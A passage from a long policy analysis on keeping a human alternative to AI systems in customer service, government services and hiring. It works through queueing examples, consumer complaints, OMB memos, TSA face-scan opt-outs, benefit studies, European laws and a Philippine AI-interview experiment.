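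Some companies have lengthened waits on purpose. Mitchell reports that in 2025 the computer maker HP imposed a 15-minute wait on people who phoned for support, hoping they would try its online services. HP dropped the policy after its staff complained that customers who got through were angry. Customer Experience Dive quotes Emily Potosky, another Gartner analyst, on a trend towards hiding human service, charging for it or shutting it down. She cited Frontier Airlines, which had closed its customer service phone line.

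Finally, the company may have already spent the money it expects to save before it knows whether the AI will save it. If the bank's budget for next year assumes 16 fewer salaries, the head of the card team can keep two of those people only by asking for new money and admitting that the AI project fell short. Bussewitz (2026), writing for the Associated Press about employers that rehire people after AI-related layoffs, reports that some companies cut jobs to pay for the AI itself, so the money from those salaries has already gone to the software. Ross calls the usual outcome a "cut fast, rehire later" trap, which companies fall into by cutting staff based on what they expect AI to do.

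Competition is unlikely to correct all this, because people rarely test a bank's phone line before they open an account.

### What complaints show

Nobody seems to have published how long a company's customers waited to reach staff before and after it automated most of its contacts. That comparison would settle whether the human route has worsened. Most of the evidence is complaints.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that handles complaints about banks and lenders, published an early official account, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, in 2023. It found that all ten of the largest American commercial banks used chatbots, and estimated that 37% of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. The banks used chatbots mainly to cut costs, reportedly saving about $0.70 per interaction.

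One customer had a credit card payment due that day, and the virtual assistant kept sending her in circles until she expected a late fee. Another person received a debt collector's letter about a debt he said he did not owe. The phone system wanted an account number, and the online chat told him to log in, but he had no account with the company. A third customer and her mortgage company spent two weeks trying to reach a person about an apparent freeze on her credit report, which was holding up her refinancing. (The CFPB does not give the complainants' names or sexes, and the pronouns here are for convenience.)

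The complaint closest to the bank customer's concerned a disputed transaction. A chat agent promised to open a dispute and give a provisional refund within 48 hours, but no dispute appeared. A second agent confirmed that the first had never opened one and promised to do it, but again none appeared, and the customer was writing to a third agent. It isn't clear whether these agents were people. The CFPB noted that "highly scripted representatives" can fail in the same way as chatbots because only certain words trigger a dispute, and whether the agents were people would have made little difference to this customer.

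These complaints show that people got stuck and that some of them expected to lose money as a result. They don't show how often this happened, because people whose problem the chatbot solved had no reason to write to a federal agency. They also date from a time when many banks' chatbots followed fixed rules. A current language model would handle the man who had no account better, if its tools let it do anything without an account number.

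More recent complaints concern Bilt, an American company whose credit cards let people earn points by paying rent. It relaunched the cards in early 2026 with a new partner bank, and some customers' rent and mortgage payments failed. Protect Borrowers' *Bilt's Embrace of Agentic AI to Provide Customer Service Highlights Emerging Risks* (2026) describes what happened when they sought help from the AI agents that handle Bilt's basic customer service. A law student in Boston said that Bilt charged her at once but paid her landlord almost a week late. The text bot replied that the company was too busy and that she should email. When she did, she got a generic automated reply. Other cardholders reportedly got the message that "live specialist support isn't available due to high volume".

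Protect Borrowers, a campaigning organisation, wrote to ask the CFPB to investigate Bilt. It relied on customers' testimonials and on social media posts collected by Jason Mikula, a financial technology journalist. These customers were presumably among the worst affected. A company with an all-human call centre might also have struggled that week, so the episode doesn't prove that automation caused the failure.

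The queueing example leaves out the risk of a sudden surge in requests for staff. When a payment system breaks, it creates thousands of problems that an AI system has no power to fix, and customers the AI would normally deal with start asking for a person. In the example, nine people can take at most 60 nine-minute calls an hour and normally get 40, so they are overwhelmed once 20 of the 160 customers who would usually stay with the AI system need a person as well. A company that relies heavily on AI should decide in advance whom it will move to the phones on such a day, and train them.

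New York City cited new research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy when it proposed its rule on automated customer service in October, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). The citation shows that the research influenced the city, but it does not independently confirm the complaints about Bilt, because one of the two organisations had been campaigning on the subject since at least March.

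Consumer groups and journalists have published many individual stories, such as Amy Pollick's two weeks with PayPal, but none appears to have run a systematic test in which people with the same problem try to reach a person at many companies. Such a test would be inexpensive. Twenty volunteers could take one scripted problem to 50 companies, on different days and at different times, and record how long it took to reach someone with the power to solve it. Repeating the test every six months would show whether human service was getting worse, which complaints alone cannot show.

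### Companies that brought staff back

When a company cuts staff and then rehires them, that is better evidence than a complaint, because the company is paying to reverse its own decision. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. It had relied on an AI chatbot to cut costs, but began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Bussewitz reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg News that the company had relied on the chatbot too much. She adds that it is hard to know how common such reversals are.

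Gibson reports on a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders, in which 21% said their organisation had reduced its human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Seven percent had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to do so within the next 18 months. If every organisation that rehired had also cut agents because of AI, a third of those that made such cuts have already rehired some people. The true share could be lower, because some of the earlier reductions may have had other causes. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) also gives a figure of about a third from some studies, but that figure covers all kinds of work and includes companies that only regretted replacing people.

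A company may rehire because it has grown, or because its AI system handled less than the vendor promised, so rehiring doesn't prove that customers had been waiting longer. Not every company that let its service decline would think it worth fixing. The rehiring figures are probably a poor measure of how many routes to a human have got worse, and could be too high or too low.

In the survey, four in five leaders reported no reduction due to AI, and the average cut among the rest was about a sixth, far below the bank's 70% cut in the worked example. The share of leaders reporting cuts is also changing slowly. In October 2025 it was 20% of 321 leaders, according to Gartner (2026). Most large companies may therefore not yet have reached the point where a team is too small to cover a single absence. Smaller companies, and specialist teams within large ones, will reach it sooner.

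Hiring freezes deserve more attention than layoffs. In the survey of 275 leaders, 45% reported a freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business, while only 20% used forced reductions. Under a freeze, the team shrinks whenever someone resigns, without anyone deciding that seven people are enough. The bank might lose the two employees who understand card disputes and keep five who don't. A company with a freeze should therefore set a minimum size for each team, based on the longest wait it will accept, and exempt the team from the freeze when it falls below that minimum.

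### Whether AI can shorten waits for everyone

Automation can help people who want a human, as companies often argue, by clearing easy questions out of the queue. With nine staff, for example, the 40 callers who reach a person wait 35 seconds instead of 50, and the other 160 don't wait at all. But the company has to keep some of the staff it could otherwise cut, and its own statistics may not show whether it has done so.

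If the bank keeps eight people, callers to staff wait 1.6 minutes, nearly twice as long as before the AI system. But the average wait across all 200 customers falls from 50 seconds to 19, because the 160 who use the AI system don't wait at all. The bank could truthfully announce that it had cut the average wait by more than half, even though people who declined the AI system waited longer. It should publish the wait for staff separately, measured from the moment a person first asks for one.

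Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, give the most careful argument that a chatbot can improve human service. In their mathematical model, a company chooses how many live agents to employ, how well to train a chatbot, and when agents should pass a difficult case to a more expensive expert. Customers learn how each channel performs and choose one or go elsewhere.

In one of the paper's scenarios, the most profitable design without a chatbot employs three agents, who make one attempt at each problem and then transfer the customer. Adding a chatbot that solves about 30% of requests raises profit by 41% with no other change. Because the chatbot reduces the agents' workload, the company can raise profit further by letting them stay with each customer until the problem is solved. The most profitable design overall combines the chatbot with two agents who work this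 way. The smaller staff gives better service because the agents now have time for it and because good service attracts customers.

The conclusion depends on customers being able to respond to good service. An electronics shop may gain buyers by offering it, but a customer with $240 missing from her account is not deciding whether to place an order. The main model also has no queue. A customer who finds the agents busy either turns to the chatbot or leaves, so the results don't cover waiting times. The most profitable design can also be bad for people who refuse AI. In three of the twelve combinations of wages and chatbot costs that Dada and colleagues tried, the company employs no live agents at this first stage, and customers can reach the human expert only through the chatbot.

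In a survey that accompanies the model, customers preferred a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent explains the problem to the next one before leaving, to a "cold" one, which puts them in a new queue without passing on any context. They preferred it even when it meant a longer wait. A warm transfer occupies two employees at once, so a company that promises one has to include that time in its staffing calculation.

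There seems to be no field evidence that AI has shortened waits for people who choose staff, but there is better evidence that AI can help the staff. In the Taobao experiment by Ni and colleagues, agents with an AI assistant had shorter chats on average. Small time savings make a large difference to a small team. If the bank's seven employees finished each call in eight minutes instead of nine, the mean wait would fall from 5.5 minutes to about two. The bank could get part of that saving even if it let staff use AI only to search for information.

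### Predicting how many people will want a person

The number of staff the bank needs depends on how many customers will decline the AI system, which companies may underestimate. A manager who assumes that customers choose whichever route is quickest on average will expect too few people in the queue for staff, because customers are also reluctant to start with a chatbot that may fail, which Kagan and colleagues call gatekeeper aversion.

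The researchers separated two causes of this reluctance. In one version of the experiment, participants who chose the two-stage process always went through both stages and knew exactly how long it would take. People still avoided it, which shows that they disliked the transfer itself. They avoided it even more when they could not know whether the first stage would succeed, so they also disliked the risk. Better chatbots reduce both problems because fewer customers need a transfer, but some people will go straight to a person as long as there is any real chance of failure.

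Suppose the bank expects 80% of callers to stay with the AI system and only 70% do. Staff then get 60 calls an hour, 20 more than planned. Even if the extra calls are easy and take six minutes each, eight hours of work arrive every hour. Seven employees cannot keep up, and nine would leave callers waiting more than five minutes. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of the study, finds in an illustrative case that companies which fail to anticipate this behaviour make poorer decisions about staff and technology and incur higher costs.

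Kagan and colleagues also tested ways to make people more willing to use the chatbot. Participants used it more when they were shown the average total time for each route. When the waits were short, they also used it more if it admitted that it couldn't solve a problem instead of always suggesting something. In a model fitted to the participants' choices, such measures saved up to 19.7% of staffing costs in a moderately busy service. A company can ethically adopt both measures if the times it shows are accurate, because both persuade people with true information.

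They also recommend giving customers faster access to staff after the chatbot has failed. This removes a reason to avoid the chatbot and seems fair to customers who have already spent time on it, but unless the company adds staff, people who declined the chatbot wait longer. Suppose again that in the team of seven, half the callers declined the AI system and half come from its failures, with calls of equal length. If callers from the failures always go first, they wait 1.4 minutes on average, and those who declined wait 9.7 minutes. With a team of nine, the waits are 18 and 53 seconds. A company that is short of staff should therefore serve everyone in order of arrival, though priority does little harm when there are enough staff.

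New laws may also increase the number of people who ask for staff. In January 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast that regulatory changes related to AI would raise the volume of "assisted" service (contacts that staff handle) by 30% by 2028. According to IT-Online, Gartner expects regulators to press for a right to talk to a human and customers to use it. Mitchell gives the figure as "as much as 30%", which turns a central estimate into an upper limit.

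The estimate comes from Gartner, a consultancy that sells advice to the companies that would have to prepare, and was made before any broad American right to reach a person had taken effect. Gartner's earlier expectations about regulation were only partly right. Customer Experience Dive reported that Gartner thought the EU was most likely to take up the issue first, but California has passed a general right to ask for a person, while the EU as a whole has not.

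A single percentage increase in staff contacts can't fit every company. In the worked example, staff handle 40 of 200 contacts, so a 30% increase means 12 more. Only 7.5% of the customers now using the AI system would have to ask for a person, which is plausible because about half of the participants in Kagan and colleagues' preliminary tests chose the live agent on equal terms. But if staff already handled 160 of the 200 contacts, a 30% increase would bring them to 208, more than the company receives. A new right should have the largest effect where the company has automated most and where customers have found it hardest to get out of the AI system.

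If the bank received 12 more calls an hour, the mean wait with nine staff would rise from 35 seconds to about 4.4 minutes. Two more employees would bring it back to 36 seconds. That is a 22% increase in staff, smaller than the increase in calls, because larger teams use their people more efficiently. This is some comfort to a company worried about the cost of a legal right to a human, and AI may not stay cheap. In the same set of forecasts, Gartner expects generative AI to cost more than $3 for each problem it resolves by 2030, more than many offshore human agents, as vendors stop subsidising their prices and companies give the systems harder work. That forecast could easily be wrong if models become cheaper.

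The bank doesn't need to trust any of these forecasts if it cuts staff slowly. It could start with eleven people on the card team, which is enough for Gartner's increase, and openly offer callers a person for a few months. If calls stay near 40 an hour and the mean wait stays under a minute through the busiest half-hours, it can let the team fall to nine. If more callers ask for a person than expected, it will still have the trained employees it needs.

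## Offering a human alternative in government services

A bank that lets its card team shrink too far may lose customers, but an unemployment office doesn't face that risk and may even spend less if some claimants give up. A taxpayer who can't get through to the tax office still has to file on time.

The stakes are often higher too. The bank customer is short $240, but a family whose benefit claim stalls may lose its main income for months, and a person's freedom may depend on the result of an immigration or parole case.

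Officials also have power over the person who refuses. A bank employee annoyed by a refusal can be rude, but an airport officer can make a traveller miss a flight, and a benefits official may go on to decide the claim. People who know this may accept an AI system to avoid seeming difficult, so a low refusal rate in a public service is weak evidence that people are happy with the system.

A government can order all its agencies at once to offer a human alternative, which gives it an advantage over companies. The United States issued such an order in 2024 and withdrew it a year later.

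### The federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. In March 2024 it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum that required agencies to do much of what the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had only recommended. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces some of the memorandum's sentences directly to the Blueprint. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum.

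Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to let people "conveniently opt-out" of an AI system in favour of a human alternative, where practicable and lawful. The option had to be prominent, readily available and accessible. The requirement applied only to "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. A chatbot that explained how to fill in a form was probably exempt.

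Agencies also did not have to offer an opt-out from AI that they used solely to deal with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations. Someone whom a federal system wrongly flagged for fraud could therefore contest the result but not decline the system. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out by showing that a human alternative would be less fair, or that it would impose "undue hardship" on the agency. The fairness ground is reasonable, since some human decisions are worse than a machine's. The hardship ground is easier to abuse, because an agency that has already cut its staff will have difficulty providing a human alternative.

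The rules on appeals and opt-outs needed some limits. Stanford RegLab (2024), a research group that works with government agencies, warned OMB that special appeals against AI could bring some systems "to their knees" if the rules covered low-risk tools, such as software that reads scanned documents. It gave the Postal Service as an extreme example of an agency that could not let individuals opt out.

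*AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), written when Martorana was the federal government's chief information officer, reports that two weeks after the deadline, nearly half of the rights-impacting systems had a process for appealing "and/or" opting out. OMB had given some agencies more time. The combined figure doesn't show how many systems offered an opt-out, because a system with only an appeal process would count towards it. Agencies had reported the two separately, on the form in OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), which has one question about appeals and another about opting out in favour of a human.

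In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo kept most of the structure, as Friedler and Selbst show, but dropped the opt-out and the duty to notify people of adverse decisions.

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a human beforehand | Required where practicable, with exceptions | No general requirement |
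| Human review afterwards | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| Notice of an adverse decision made with AI | Required | No requirement |
| AI that does not meet the rules | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it |
| Annual inventory form | Asks about appeals and opt-outs | Asks about appeals |

The 2025 memo keeps the right to decline only in pilot programmes. An agency can exempt a small, temporary pilot from the usual safeguards if, among other conditions, people can opt in and out "when possible" and have enough notice to make an informed choice. A person may therefore be able to decline an AI system during a pilot but lose that option once the agency adopts it permanently. OMB still says that using AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible is a source of risk, but agencies don't have to provide a human in those cases.

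Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the remaining safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, the category that replaced rights-impacting AI. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) no longer has a question about opting out, so the public can't use the inventory to find out which agencies still offer a human alternative. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the inventory, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including a voicebot for its call centres. The department may well let veterans decline the voicebot, but the memo doesn't require it to.

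The 2025 memo still seems to be in force. OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement as of late June 2026. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also from OMB, instead covers the terms on which agencies buy language models. Any agency can still offer its own opt-out.

### Airport face scans

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at US airports, offers a human alternative to facial recognition. At many checkpoints a camera compares the traveller's face with the photo on their identity document, but travellers can decline and have an officer compare the two by eye. DataGuidance reported that in 2024 the White House gave this as an example of its new safeguards and promised that travellers could opt out without delay or losing their place in line.

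This is one of the easiest places to provide a human alternative. An officer is already present, the check used to be part of the job, and it should take seconds. People who can't reliably decline AI here will probably struggle to do so elsewhere.

*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) is the fullest record of what happens to travellers who decline TSA's face scans. It analyses 420 survey responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. The report was written for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI and wants TSA to halt the scans. The respondents were not a random sample. The League circulated the survey on social media and in newsletters while telling people that they could opt out, so respondents probably knew more about their rights than most travellers did. People who had been treated badly also had more reason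 to reply. The percentages therefore can't be applied to all travellers, but the answers show where the process fails.

The option to decline facial recognition often failed because travellers were not clearly told about it. More than half of the respondents (233) saw no sign about opting out. Of the 187 who did see one, 90 said they had received no clear information about the programme. A traveller in San Francisco described dozens of screens around the queue, none of which mentioned opting out. The opt-out notice was on a letter-size sheet of paper, readable only from directly in front of the scanner. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, published a photograph of a sign at Boston's Logan airport that stood behind barriers. Signs also tend to use vague phrases such as "biometric identity technology" instead of the clearer "facial recognition", according to research described in The Regulatory Review's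 *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*.

Among the respondents, 174 had not asked to opt out. Their reasons were:

- 83 did not know that they could.
- 48 were scanned before they had the chance.
- 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences.
- 8 simply answered that they had not asked.

An agency that recorded all 174 as having accepted the scan would have learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Some of the 83 might have agreed if asked, but only four of the 420 respondents said an officer had asked for their consent.

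Of the 237 people who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 could not tell whether they had. But 56 respondents said an officer had coerced or discouraged them, and 36 said an officer had ignored or refused their request. Twenty-three reported being told something false, for example that the scan was mandatory, that they would go on a list, or that the officer would call the police. In Fort Lauderdale, an officer told a traveller who asked to opt out that the camera had already taken the picture.

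Of the 192 respondents who described how the officers treated them, 130, or two thirds, called the treatment negative. The other 228 did not describe it, and few people bother to write about an uneventful identity check, so the share among all respondents may be lower. Still, 130 accounts of rudeness, pressure or delay are too many to put down to one or two bad-tempered officers.

Twenty-seven people said that officers had set them aside for extra manual screening, and the delay contributed to one of them missing a flight. At the Las Vegas airport in March 2025, treatment depended on the officer. One closed her lane, left a traveller waiting for five minutes, spent another five studying his documents, and suggested that he allow the photo next time. Another told a traveller who asked to opt out, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." In San Francisco, neither of the two officers whom one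 traveller dealt with had the right tool for a manual check, and fetching it took about ten minutes.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published a staff report on airport facial recognition in May 2025, after what The Record's *US surveillance watchdog says expanded use of facial recognition at airports* describes as a six-year investigation. The report also found that signs and officers' instructions had often failed to make clear that the scans were voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. An officer had misinformed Jeff Merkley, a senator campaigning on the subject. The Board's staff recommended that the scans remain voluntary and that travellers have a meaningful opportunity to decline.

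TSA's complaint records make the problem look much smaller. Buolamwini and colleagues, citing the Board's findings, report that the agency identified only 97 complaints about facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, while it receives about 2,000 reports of all kinds a day. Its complaint system had no category for facial recognition, and travellers hurrying to a gate were unlikely to complain about a scan they did not know they could refuse.

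TSA says that the scans are optional, that it deletes the photos except in limited cases, and that automated checks improve security and shorten queues. The League objects to what officers do, so restating the policy does not answer its complaint. It does not dispute that the policy makes the scans optional.

Travellers' right to decline face recognition now depends mainly on TSA's own policy, which the agency can change. A directive of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had given US citizens that right in many situations and required reviews of how the department used the technology. The department removed the directive from its website in February 2025. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) notes that nobody outside the department could tell whether the directive still applied, and that the department's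 chief privacy officer had failed to carry out the required review of TSA. OMB's opt-out is gone as well. A bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill on the subject in May 2025.

Most of these failures would be easy to fix. The camera should stay off until the traveller has chosen, and the officer should ask everyone the same question, such as "Photo, or shall I check it myself?" Travellers could then decline without having to know their rights or challenge a person in uniform. TSA would also have to keep the tools for a manual check in every lane. It would need to point the cameras away from the queue as well, because ten respondents believed they had been caught in the background of other people's photos.

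### Social Security's phone agent

The Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits to about 70 million Americans. In 2025, while cutting thousands of jobs, it put an AI agent on its national telephone line to answer routine questions. That summer it reported that callers waited less than ten minutes on average for an answer. Staff of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the cuts, made test calls at about the same time. More than half never reached a person, and those that did took an average of 102 minutes.

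Her staff made few calls, so their average could be far from the true one. But the two figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because the agency's headline figure, the "average speed of answer", leaves out the time people spend waiting for a callback. Suppose 40 people hold for 20 minutes each, and 60 accept a callback that comes after 90 minutes. The average wait is 8 minutes if each callback counts as no wait, and 62 minutes if the time before the callback is included.

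The headline figure looks better as more people choose a callback, even if callbacks are taking longer to arrive. Callers who give up while still talking to the AI agent can also be left out of the figures, because they never join the queue for staff.

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had the same problem with an older kind of automation. For the 2024 filing season, it reported an 88% "level of service" on its main telephone lines. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers inside the agency, pointed out that employees answered fewer than a third of the calls the agency received. The 88% figure excluded callers who hung up early and callers the system sent to recorded information.

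Someone who declines an AI system would want to know how long it takes, after first asking for a person, to speak with one who can deal with the case. Neither agency publishes this figure. An AI phone agent makes it easy to record, because software can note when a caller first asks. The agency would also have to include callers who asked and never got through, or the average would improve whenever someone hung up.

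### Identity checks by face scan

Before an agency pays a benefit, it has to confirm the recipient's identity. Many agencies now ask people to photograph an identity document and their own face, and software compares the two. People whose phone is too old, whose document is damaged or whose face the software fails to match need another way to prove who they are.

During the pandemic, many American states hired the company ID.me to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. Applicants who could not get through the automated check had to join a video call with a member of its staff. Two committees of the House of Representatives reported in 2022 that the average wait for that call in April 2021 was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states then using the service. Most of these applicants needed the call because they had failed the automated check, not because they had refused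 it, and many were out of work and waiting for money. A state that measured only how quickly the software verified people would have missed these delays.

The IRS came closer to offering a real choice. It had planned to require taxpayers to scan their faces to open an online account, but the plan met strong public opposition. In February 2022 it let them choose a live video interview instead, which required no biometric data. Taxpayers could choose the interview from the start, without first failing a face scan. However, a contractor conducted the interview, and taxpayers still needed a camera and a good internet connection.

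Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service, lets people verify their identity in person by taking their documents to a post office, where a clerk checks them. They have to start the process online, so this option helps people who object to a face scan more than people who can't use a computer.

An agency that relies on in-person checks needs enough staff to carry them out. In March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that people who could not verify their identity online would have to visit an office for certain services they had previously arranged by telephone. According to an internal memo's estimate, this would bring 75,000 to 85,000 more visitors a week to offices that were already losing staff. The agency had presented the offices as the alternative to the website without working out whether they could handle the extra visitors. After protests, it dropped most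 of the plan in April.

### Cutting helplines to move people online

The United Kingdom's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has tried to reduce telephone calls by moving people to its website. Most of the services there are ordinary software, but they affect someone who wants to deal with a person in much the same way as an AI system would.

HMRC closed its helpline for self-assessment tax returns for three months in the summer of 2023. In March 2024 it announced that it would close the line for half of every year, but it withdrew the plan the next day after an outcry. Two months later, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported that callers spent a combined 798 years on hold in 2022–23, more than twice as long as in 2019–20. In the first eleven months of 2023–24, callers who got through waited almost 23 minutes on average. HMRC also cut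 off about 44,000 callers who had been on hold for 70 minutes.

According to the auditors, HMRC had cut spending because it expected digital services to reduce the demand for its staff, but demand had not fallen by enough. The bank made the same mistake when it budgeted for 16 fewer salaries. The auditors' account is much stronger than the complaints about banks because they had access to HMRC's internal records.

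In January 2025 a committee of MPs accused HMRC of running a deliberately poor telephone service to push taxpayers online. HMRC's chief executive called the accusation "completely baseless". Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the queues would be the same whether HMRC wanted to discourage callers or had just budgeted badly. But HMRC was open about closing the helpline to move callers to digital services, and during the months it was closed, people could not get help with a return from that line.

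Shortly after HMRC withdrew the closure plan, the government gave it an extra £51 million for its telephone service. A company would have had to decide whether serving its callers was worth that much. HMRC got the money because MPs and journalists had criticised the waiting times, which they could do only because the figures were public.

### When local offices and caseworkers disappear

Long waits inconvenience some people and lead others to drop out and lose money they are entitled to. Two studies of American benefits measured how many people drop out.

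Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closure of local Social Security Administration offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. They compared areas that lost an office with areas that would lose one later. The number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16% in the areas around a closed office and stayed lower. The fall was largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Crowding at neighbouring offices, which had to take the extra applicants, explained more of the fall than longer journeys did. An agency that closes one office may therefore drive people away even if the next one stays open, unless it also moves the staff.

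The second study concerns Indiana, which replaced local welfare caseworkers with a remote system run by IBM. People applied online or through call centres, and no single caseworker was responsible for their case. The state had introduced the system in only some counties when it cancelled the contract in 2009. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, by Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer (2023), compares the two groups of counties. A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash welfare and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many people dropped out when they had to prove their eligibility again, and they tended to be the neediest. Medicaid enrolment stayed lower long after the state had abandoned the system.

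Both studies are better evidence than any survey because they count people who lost benefits and have a comparison group. But they measure the effect of losing a human option, and nobody in them refused an AI system. Closing an office affects everyone nearby, including people who would have been happy to use a good website. Indiana's system was also badly run, and it still employed people in its call centres. A modern AI agent that explained which document was missing might have kept some of these people enrolled.

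An agency therefore can't use these results to predict how many people will decline its AI system, or how much they will lose if it doesn't let them decline. The results do suggest who is most at risk. An agency that wants to remove its human alternative should first remove it in a few areas and compare enrolment there with enrolment in areas that still have it. It should look at new applications and renewals separately, since Indiana lost different people at each stage.

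### Laws that require a non-digital route

Some courts and parliaments in Europe have decided that public bodies can't rely on digital services alone. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on a decree that made some foreigners apply for residence permits online. Lawyers' and migrants' organisations had challenged the decree because the website often failed or had no appointments to offer. The court held that the government may make an online procedure compulsory, but only if it guarantees that people can use the service. How much the government must do depends on the purpose and complexity of the procedure, the people who use it and how well the software works.

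Residence permits are complicated, and someone who can't apply for one may lose the right to work or stay in the country. The court therefore required the government to help applicants use the website and to provide another way to apply for those who still could not do so because of how the website was designed or worked. It annulled the rules that lacked this alternative, and the government added one in 2023.

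For AI systems, this would be called failure escalation. The ruling doesn't help an applicant who can use the website but would rather hand her papers to a clerk. Even applicants who can't use it have had trouble. France's Defender of Rights, an independent official who handles complaints about public services, reported at the end of 2024 that complaints about residence permits had risen by 400% in four years, and linked many of them to the online system.

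Brussels has gone further with an ordinance, passed by its regional parliament in January 2024, that requires public bodies offering a service online to provide it in person, by telephone and by post as well. People don't have to try the website first or explain why they can't use it, so the rule also protects those who simply prefer not to. Public bodies are exempt where the alternatives would be a disproportionate burden, much like the "undue hardship" waiver in OMB's 2024 memo. Associations that work with people who struggle to read criticised this exception. In Geneva, voters added a right to "digital integrity" to the canton's constitution in 2023, including a right to an offline life, but the phrase is so broad that courts will have to decide much of what it means.

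These laws may work better for websites than for AI systems. A telephone line gives people an alternative to an online form, and legislators probably assumed that a person would answer. If an AI agent answers, a public body could argue that it still offers a telephone service. Article 22 of the GDPR does not require a person to answer, so a legislature that wants people to be able to reach a human should specify "a member of staff" in the law.

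### Making refusals visible

TSA's 97 complaints and Social Security's ten-minute waits show how official figures can miss people who want a human. A public body that uses an AI system should publish, for each service and each office:

- how many people it dealt with, and how many of them asked for a person
- how many of those reached one, and how many gave up or went back to the AI system
- the median wait from the first request to speaking with a member of staff, and the wait that one person in ten exceeded, with callbacks included
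- how many cases the first member of staff settled
- how many complaints it received about refusing the AI system, as a category of their own
- any waiver or exception it has used to avoid offering a person, with the reason

Most of these numbers already exist in telephone and case-management systems. In 2024, federal agencies also answered the question about opting out, so OMB could restore it to the inventory form with little new work.

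Counting refusals carries a risk in government because some travellers already feared that opting out would put them on a list. TSA doesn't need names to count refusals, since an officer could press a button for each manual check to give the agency a daily total for every checkpoint. A benefits office does have to store the refusal with the claimant's file, but it should hide that note from whoever decides her claim and from any fraud-detection software, and tell her so. A small office may also have to combine several months of figures so that nobody can work out who refused.

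A low count of manual checks needs investigating before anyone treats it as good news. If one airport records manual checks for 2% of travellers and a similar one records almost none, the second may have a hidden sign or officers who refuse requests. TSA could send staff in plain clothes to ask for a manual check and time how long it takes.

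## Offering a human alternative in hiring

A job applicant who asks for a human interviewer may reveal something the employer would like to know, whereas a traveller who asks for a manual identity check reveals very little. An applicant who stammers, for example, can't tell who will read his request. A manager might conclude that he is bad with technology or will be awkward to work with, or might correctly guess that he has a disability.

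Applicants who choose a person could be better or worse workers, on average, than those who choose the AI system. If applicants suspect that the employer is looking at their choice, many will accept the AI interviewer to be safe, and hardly anyone will use the human route. The bank customer doesn't have this problem, because her wish to talk to a person has no bearing on whether the $240 charge is hers.

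Applicants also compete with each other, so one who waits an extra week for an interview may lose the job to somebody else. A bank can still refund a customer after the same delay.

### The Philippine interview experiment

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with AI interviews for call centre jobs in the Philippines, run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that belongs to the outsourcing group Teleperformance. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter. In the other 13,396 cases, the applicant could choose between the two.

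The AI interviewer spoke with applicants by telephone, using the same guide as the recruiters. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would decide whether to hire them. After the interview, applicants took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. Whether the interviewer was an AI or a human, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and test scores and made the decision.

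| Share of all applications | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Offers were therefore 12% more likely after an AI interview, and all three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Only 15% of the PSG recruiters surveyed had predicted more offers with the AI interviewer, and 36% had predicted fewer. A revised version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

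The AI interviewer's median interview covered nine of the fourteen possible topics in the guide, compared with five for human recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because the applicant did not meet a requirement. Recruiters also scored the AI system's interviews higher than their own, mostly by giving middling marks instead of low ones.

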